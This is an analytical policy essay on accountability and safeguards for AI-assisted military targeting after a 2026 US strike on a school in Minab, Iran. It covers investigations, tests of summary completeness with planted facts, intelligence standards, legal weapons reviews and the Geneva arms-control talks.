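The mission noted that its evidence included no American response to its requests for information. Shalev (2026) reports in the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. After the report appeared, the White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In these statements, neither the White House nor the State Department disputed the facts about the building or explained how it got on the list.

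The Straits Times reports that in June President Trump, citing an investigation, said "nobody" purposefully attacked a girls' school. If he was right, officers did not knowingly attack children, but they could still be guilty of recklessness or dereliction, because neither requires an intent to hit a school.

The Pentagon had already upgraded its initial inquiry to what Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* calls a 15-6 investigation, an administrative procedure that can lead to discipline. Prospect doubts that individual sanctions will follow. International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, and Pentagon rules require investigation of possible violations of the law of war. These duties to investigate do not oblige the Pentagon to publish its findings, so it can say that it is meeting them while withholding the results.

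Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, argues that an inquiry should examine all available information whatever its classification, including mission records, the type of munition and its fuse setting. This evidence would help show where the missile was meant to land. To assign responsibility for relying on software, investigators would also need to know who nominated the building, what the screen showed when someone approved it, and who dismissed any alert. They could learn some of this from the software's records, but only the people involved can explain what they believed the software had checked.

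Congress could order the Pentagon to release the inquiry, either in a separate bill or in the annual defence authorisation act. A disclosure clause in one chamber's version of that act has no legal force unless it stays in the final text and becomes law. If the law only required the Pentagon to brief the armed services committees, that could satisfy members of Congress but leave the families in Minab with nothing. If it required publication, the Pentagon could still put the most important findings in a classified annex. To support accountability, the public version would have to state at least which checks the staff skipped and at what level of command.

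Delay could prevent punishment in some cases. Under American military law, a commander generally has two years from an offence to impose minor punishment without a trial, and prosecutors have five years to bring most charges before a court-martial. For neglect in the days before the strike, the two-year period would end in February 2028. For an official who left the school's entry uncorrected and moved to another post in 2020, both periods have probably ended.

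## What would justify relying on a summary

Before a strike, a commander has to decide whether a summary is good enough to act on. Relying on it is justified if the commander has good grounds to believe that, for this task and these data, the summary would have included any fact that ruled out the attack. Accurate sentences alone are not enough, because they give the commander no reason to think the summary would have mentioned, for example, a queue of families.

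The words "for this task and these data" matter because relying on the same software can be justified in one place but not in another. The table uses the software from the invented list of 1,000 targets and assumes that it still shows 90 per cent of reports of civilian use. The table varies how many sites have changed and how many of those changes anyone recorded.

| Sites that have changed to civilian use | Changes that anyone recorded | Chance that an unmarked site is civilian |
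|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 0.2% |
| 2% | Half | 1.1% |
| 20% | All | 2.4% |
| 20% | Half | 12% |

The last row could describe a district that has just taken in thousands of displaced people. About one unmarked site in eight there is civilian, although the software works as well as in the first row. Only new collection, not better software, can supply the missing half of the records, so a commander who knows that nobody has watched a district has weak grounds for relying on any summary of it.

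How low that chance must be depends, as with feasible precautions, on the harm a mistake could do and the cost of another check.

### What the screen would have to show

Suppose the major's page on the warehouse looked like this:

> One source, dated 14 January, indicates a possible rocket store, but a second analyst thinks the crates held pipes. Covered lorries were seen at night in February. A search for civilian use found families queueing at the loading door on 12 April. The last look inside was in January, and that entry expired on 14 March. Intercepts, aid agencies' lists of sites and reports held by the neighbouring command were not searched.

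He could read it in the same 20 seconds, and several of its lines would give him a reason to stop.

Each line of the summary should link to its source report, although these links would not show what the summary left out. A second link could open the reports that the search found but the summary did not use. If the language model received 20 passages and used six, an officer could skim the other 14 in a few minutes. The officer would still not see passages that ranked below the top 20.

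Dates let the reader judge whether a fact is likely to have changed, and an expiry date turns that judgement into a rule. The right period varies widely. A man's location may be worthless after an hour, while a steelworks may stay a steelworks for decades. If 1 per cent of buildings change use each month, as in the earlier invented example, an entry has about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong after two months and a 70 per cent chance after ten years. An expired entry should come off the list until somebody renews it, because a warning may have no effect if a senior officer can override it, as the reported alerts before Minab suggest. Renewal should also require a new observation, because staff looked at the school's entry several times without correcting it.

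A summary needs to preserve doubt and dissent. Keeping "possible" and "one source" takes three words. One sentence on the second analyst's view about the pipes would let the major know that someone who read the reports disagreed about what they meant.

The search for civilian use should be separate from the general summary and should run on every target, even those nobody doubts. It works best if a person or a different program does it, so that a single fault is less likely to hide the same report from both checks. It should also go beyond military files. The Decoder reports one idea for doing this, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would pass anomalies to a person. An armed group could put a fake school on a public map, but the attacking force would only have to check that target again. A more serious weakness is that public maps are incomplete in many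 of the places where wars happen and don't show temporary gatherings, such as people queuing for flour.

If a summary lists the sources the software did not search, the reader can judge how much weight to give to the absence of information. In Minab, such a list might have included the tool that held the analyst's 2019 remark. But the software can list only the systems it has a record of, so a named person has to keep an inventory of every place where relevant reports are stored. The list must also be specific to the target, because officers would soon stop reading a standard disclaimer that appeared on every page.

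Logs should preserve the question, the page as the user saw it, any alerts, the passages the model received and the model version. Running the question again after a strike may not reproduce the page, because a model's wording can vary and the armed force may have replaced the model. Logs help the next commander, though not the major making the current decision, because without them nobody can learn which omissions preceded which mistakes.

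The company that built the model may have no record of how it was used. Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we don't know exactly how these models were used" when they asked him about Minab. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote to shareholders in February 2026 that a platform should have "functional audit logs", according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* (2026). He was writing about protecting privacy, and a log built for that purpose records who opened which file. That record is useful, but an investigator would also need the summary itself.

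Finally, people who have not seen the summaries should read the complete files for a random sample of targets. This rarely prevents an attack on a particular civilian site. If they read the files on 300 of the 982 unmarked sites and found no sign of civilian use, as many as eight civilian sites could still be on the list, at 95 per cent confidence. At an hour per file, the reading would take 300 hours. Sampling is still worthwhile because it can reveal kinds of omission nobody had imagined. But with two civilian sites among the 982, a sample of 300 would contain an average of 0.6 civilian sites, so a force that relied only on real cases would need many such samples to learn how often its software omits a decisive fact.

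### Testing with planted facts

A tester can avoid that wait by planting the facts. The tester takes realistic files, perhaps old ones on buildings that are no longer of interest, and adds to each a report containing one sign of civilian use. The system then summarizes the files as it normally would, in answer to the questions staff usually ask. Someone who knows what was planted judges whether an officer reading each summary would have learned of the civilian use.

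The planted facts should differ in how plainly they are stated and where they appear in the files. One might be stated with the word "school", another might be only a mention of a bus at eight each morning, and a third might have a local spelling or appear in a badly translated intercept. Developers should not see the files in advance, or they may tune the product to them.

Counting facts both after the search and in the finished summary helps show where they are lost. Suppose the search finds 285 of 300 planted reports and 270 of the facts reach the summary, so completeness is 90 per cent. The search lost 15 facts and the writing lost another 15, so telling the model to write more thorough summaries could recover at most half of the loss.

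The result also needs a margin of error. If the trials are independent, 270 out of 300 is compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about 86 to 93 per cent. A perfect score has a margin too. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of 300 independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A supplier whose product found all 300 facts in a test could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses no more than about 1 fact in 100. A system that misses 1 in 100 would still pass such a test about once in 20 attempts. The claim relies on the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no misses. Showing that a system misses no more than 1 fact in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

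If 2 per cent of 13,000 targets, or 260 sites, had changed to civilian use, even a system that missed only 1 per cent of such changes would leave two or three of those sites unmarked.

The trials must also be independent. A tester who writes ten stories and rewords each 30 times has 300 files but may learn little more than from ten. With no misses in ten independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Results for a single kind of fact are also less certain, because they come from fewer files. If only 60 of the 300 files involve schools, the true miss rate for schools could be as high as about 5 per cent even with no misses in those 60.

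The test should also include files that contain no evidence of civilian use. A program that printed "possible civilian use" on every page would flag every planted fact, but it would be useless because staff would learn to ignore the warning.

### Why a good score may not carry over to a war

Testers can plant only the signs they have thought of, and they tend to write them more clearly than a tired drone crew would. The test also covers only facts that somebody recorded, so it does not address the second column of the table above. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that it is almost impossible to build a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that test data from one conflict may not suit another.

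These are good reasons to treat a test score as the highest reliability a commander may assume, and to repeat the test with files from the new theatre as soon as any exist. They do little to justify skipping the test, because a system that leaves out planted mentions of flour queues when it summarises tidy files is unlikely to do better with messy ones.

War also shortens the time for testing. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in two weeks and connected them to Maven. They had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of each, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The article is based on a single interview with the command's chief data and AI officer. One tool summarised the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements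 in about 15 seconds, work that had taken four or five people hours. Another picked out diplomatic cables about matters such as overflight restrictions.

These were logistics tools, where an omission would more often delay an aircraft than kill civilians. But the same schedule would be far too short for a targeting tool, because writing 300 planted reports at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, before scoring any summaries.

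It is also unclear who would do the testing. An article on Maven, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), cites a Brennan Center report that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office. If so, the office best placed to run an independent test has lost much of its capacity while the software has spread.

### Standards for intelligence that people write

American intelligence agencies already have rules meant to stop a short assessment from misleading its reader. Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. Under the directive, they should also draw on all relevant information available and identify critical gaps. It assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55 to 80 per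 cent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent). Directive 206, on sourcing, requires finished analysis to cite its sources and describe their strengths and weaknesses.

These rules would produce much of the page above if applied to the warehouse. They would require it to disclose the single source, the doubt about the crates and the lack of any recent look inside. They don't set an expiry date for a target entry or call for a measured rate of omission. A human analyst has usually read the reports and can answer questions about them, so the directives can rely partly on professional training, whereas software needs to be tested.

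A language model can copy the wording of these standards without meeting them. It can print "likely" beside a judgement because analysts' reports often do, even though nothing in the system estimated a probability. To show that the software uses the word as Directive 203 defines it, someone would have to collect the judgements it called likely and check that between 55 and 80 per cent turned out to be true.

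The standards also assume that a person wrote the product. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to the article that SoylentNews reposted. An agency could still apply the directives to such a product by naming an official who is responsible for it. Otherwise, nobody has judged the quality of the sources, even if the product includes a statement about it.

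*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined how to convey AI-enriched intelligence to senior officials and ministers. It found that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work, but that analysts who don't use it risk missing relevant information. It recommended presenting assessments in layers, with a plain account first, followed by technical detail for readers who want it. It also recommended training, formal accreditation of AI systems used in intelligence analysis, and short optional briefings before high-stakes decisions.

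A layered summary suits a minister with an afternoon to prepare better than an officer with 20 seconds, who will read only the top layer. If the age of the evidence or the existence of a conflicting report appears only in the second layer, it is omitted in practice, like the April report behind the count of 214 sources. The top layer should therefore include the newest date, any conflict and a list of the systems that were not searched, while model names and test methods can go below.

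### Palantir's re-checking tool

After the strike on the school, Palantir modified its software so that it could recheck the intelligence behind a proposed target. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the change was meant to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This is close to the separate search described above, and it is the right task to give the software.

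Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS News on 11 October 2026 that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that human error was the likely cause of the strike. He said the company had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own", and claimed that one person could now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks.

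No public source reports how many entries the tool has flagged, how many of those were wrong, or how many civilian sites it missed. It is also unclear whether the tool can search systems that are not connected to the target database. If it can't, the tool would not have found the analyst's remark about Minab, though it might have found the school in newer images.

One obvious test is to run the tool on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February 2026. Passing would prove little, because the developers built the tool with that case in mind, though failing would be strong evidence against it. Testing it on several hundred planted facts of other kinds would be much better. Someone should also measure whether officers check less once they have the tool, because less checking could cancel out its benefit.

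Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says, NDTV reports. A commander approving a target never sees the contract, so the tool's limits need to be shown on the screen.

### Whether weapons reviews cover summarising software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey think this duty arguably binds every state as customary law. Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

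The case for legally reviewing a program that summarises reports rests on the word "method", since the program is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. If a force chooses what to bomb largely from ranked lists and summaries, the software has changed how the force fights. The objection is that maps, radios and spreadsheets also inform attacks, and nobody wants lawyers to review them all. A workable rule would be to review software whose output regularly determines whether staff treat a person or building as a target. This would cover a program that summarises reports for targeting, but not an ordinary spreadsheet.

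Even a full legal review could miss the main danger. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the Israeli systems Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed one, because the trouble lay less in their design than in how the army used them. A reviewer who asked whether a list of names was inherently unlawful would have to answer no. The reviewer would also need to ask how long officers spent checking each name, which was reportedly about 20 seconds for Lavender.

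Software also changes after the review. Assaad and Dorsey describe Project Maven's shift from analysing video to targeting as "intention creep" and say that such a change should trigger a new review. The same reasoning applies when a force replaces the model that writes the summaries.

Reviewers could deal with both problems by approving the software only for stated uses. They might permit summaries for finding and sorting possible targets, forbid approving a target from the summary alone, and name the languages, file types and model version that the tests covered. The software's approval would lapse when any of these changed. Reviewers could repeat the planted test after every update, although a full legal review each time would be impractical. Scoring 300 summaries at two minutes each would take one person ten hours.

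### Proposals and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Secretary-General in April 2025 that military decision-support software should assist the people who make legal judgements without replacing them. This position fits the definition of justified reliance well, but it doesn't explain how to show that a given system meets that definition.

Human Rights Watch went much further in a briefing for informal UN exchanges in June 2026, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had rules to ensure, among other things, that systems are traceable and reliable and that they work at a speed and scale people can follow. Human Rights Watch also asked states to develop common practices for testing, auditing and review after attacks.

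The briefing's strongest argument is that forces are fielding systems before anyone knows how they behave, and the lack of published figures on completeness supports it. But "basis" could also cover software that prevents an attack by finding a school, since that too shapes a targeting decision. A moratorium that stopped such searches could leave civilians less protected than before. A narrower moratorium would bar forces from using AI output to nominate or approve a target, but allow them to use it to object to one.

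Blanchard and Bruun (2025) are more cautious in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They say diplomats could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these options, so the choice depends on political appetite. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process, reuse lessons on human oversight from the weapons talks, and fund research on what those talks never examined.

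The existing talks have since become less promising. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, and Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the parties settled early on 21 November for a text that asks them "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, but that instrument may not be legally binding.

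The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. Even a treaty would probably not have covered AI summaries, because the definition under discussion covers systems that select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being", and an officer who clicks "approve" after 20 seconds has intervened.

The US government prefers voluntary commitments. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, calls for rigorous testing and for documentation that defence personnel can audit, but it is not legally binding. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a White House pledge to adopt internal controls and work with external auditors. Palantir did not sign. Sankar said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the pledge was for companies that make AI models and that nobody had asked Palantir to join. An audit of the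 model alone would miss any report that the platform's search never passed to the model.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. A pause is useful because the fault that hid one school may be hiding others on the same list. It also has a drawback if staff must return to a slower search that misses more. Pausing only the attacks that share the suspected fault, such as those on fixed sites with expired entries, would keep most of the benefit.

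### The costs in time and secrecy

Commanders can fairly object that these measures take time, although software can print dates, list unsearched systems and save logs without delaying anyone. The separate search would take 167 hours for 1,000 targets if a person spent ten minutes on each result. But Sankar's claim implies that the software cuts 4,000 hours of staff work to four, counting 40-hour weeks. If that work covered 1,000 targets, the search would use about 4 per cent of the time saved.

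A force could also waive the slower checks for urgent targets that appear during combat. NDTV reports that Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when a state chooses to start the operation.

Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because a link to a source report can reveal that an informant exists, and the officer reading the summary may lack the clearance to open it. The system could still flag that a restricted report conflicts with the assessment and give the name of a cleared person to call. That person would need the authority to hold the attack, because the officer cannot weigh a report he is not allowed to read.

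Publishing test results also carries a risk, because an enemy who learned exactly which signs of civilian use the software flags could fake them at a rocket store. Armed forces can reduce that risk by giving the detailed results to cleared auditors outside the chain of command and publishing only the number of trials, the number of misses and the kinds of file tested. An enemy would learn very little from those three facts, and outsiders could use them to judge, for the first time, whether a commander had good grounds for trusting the summary.
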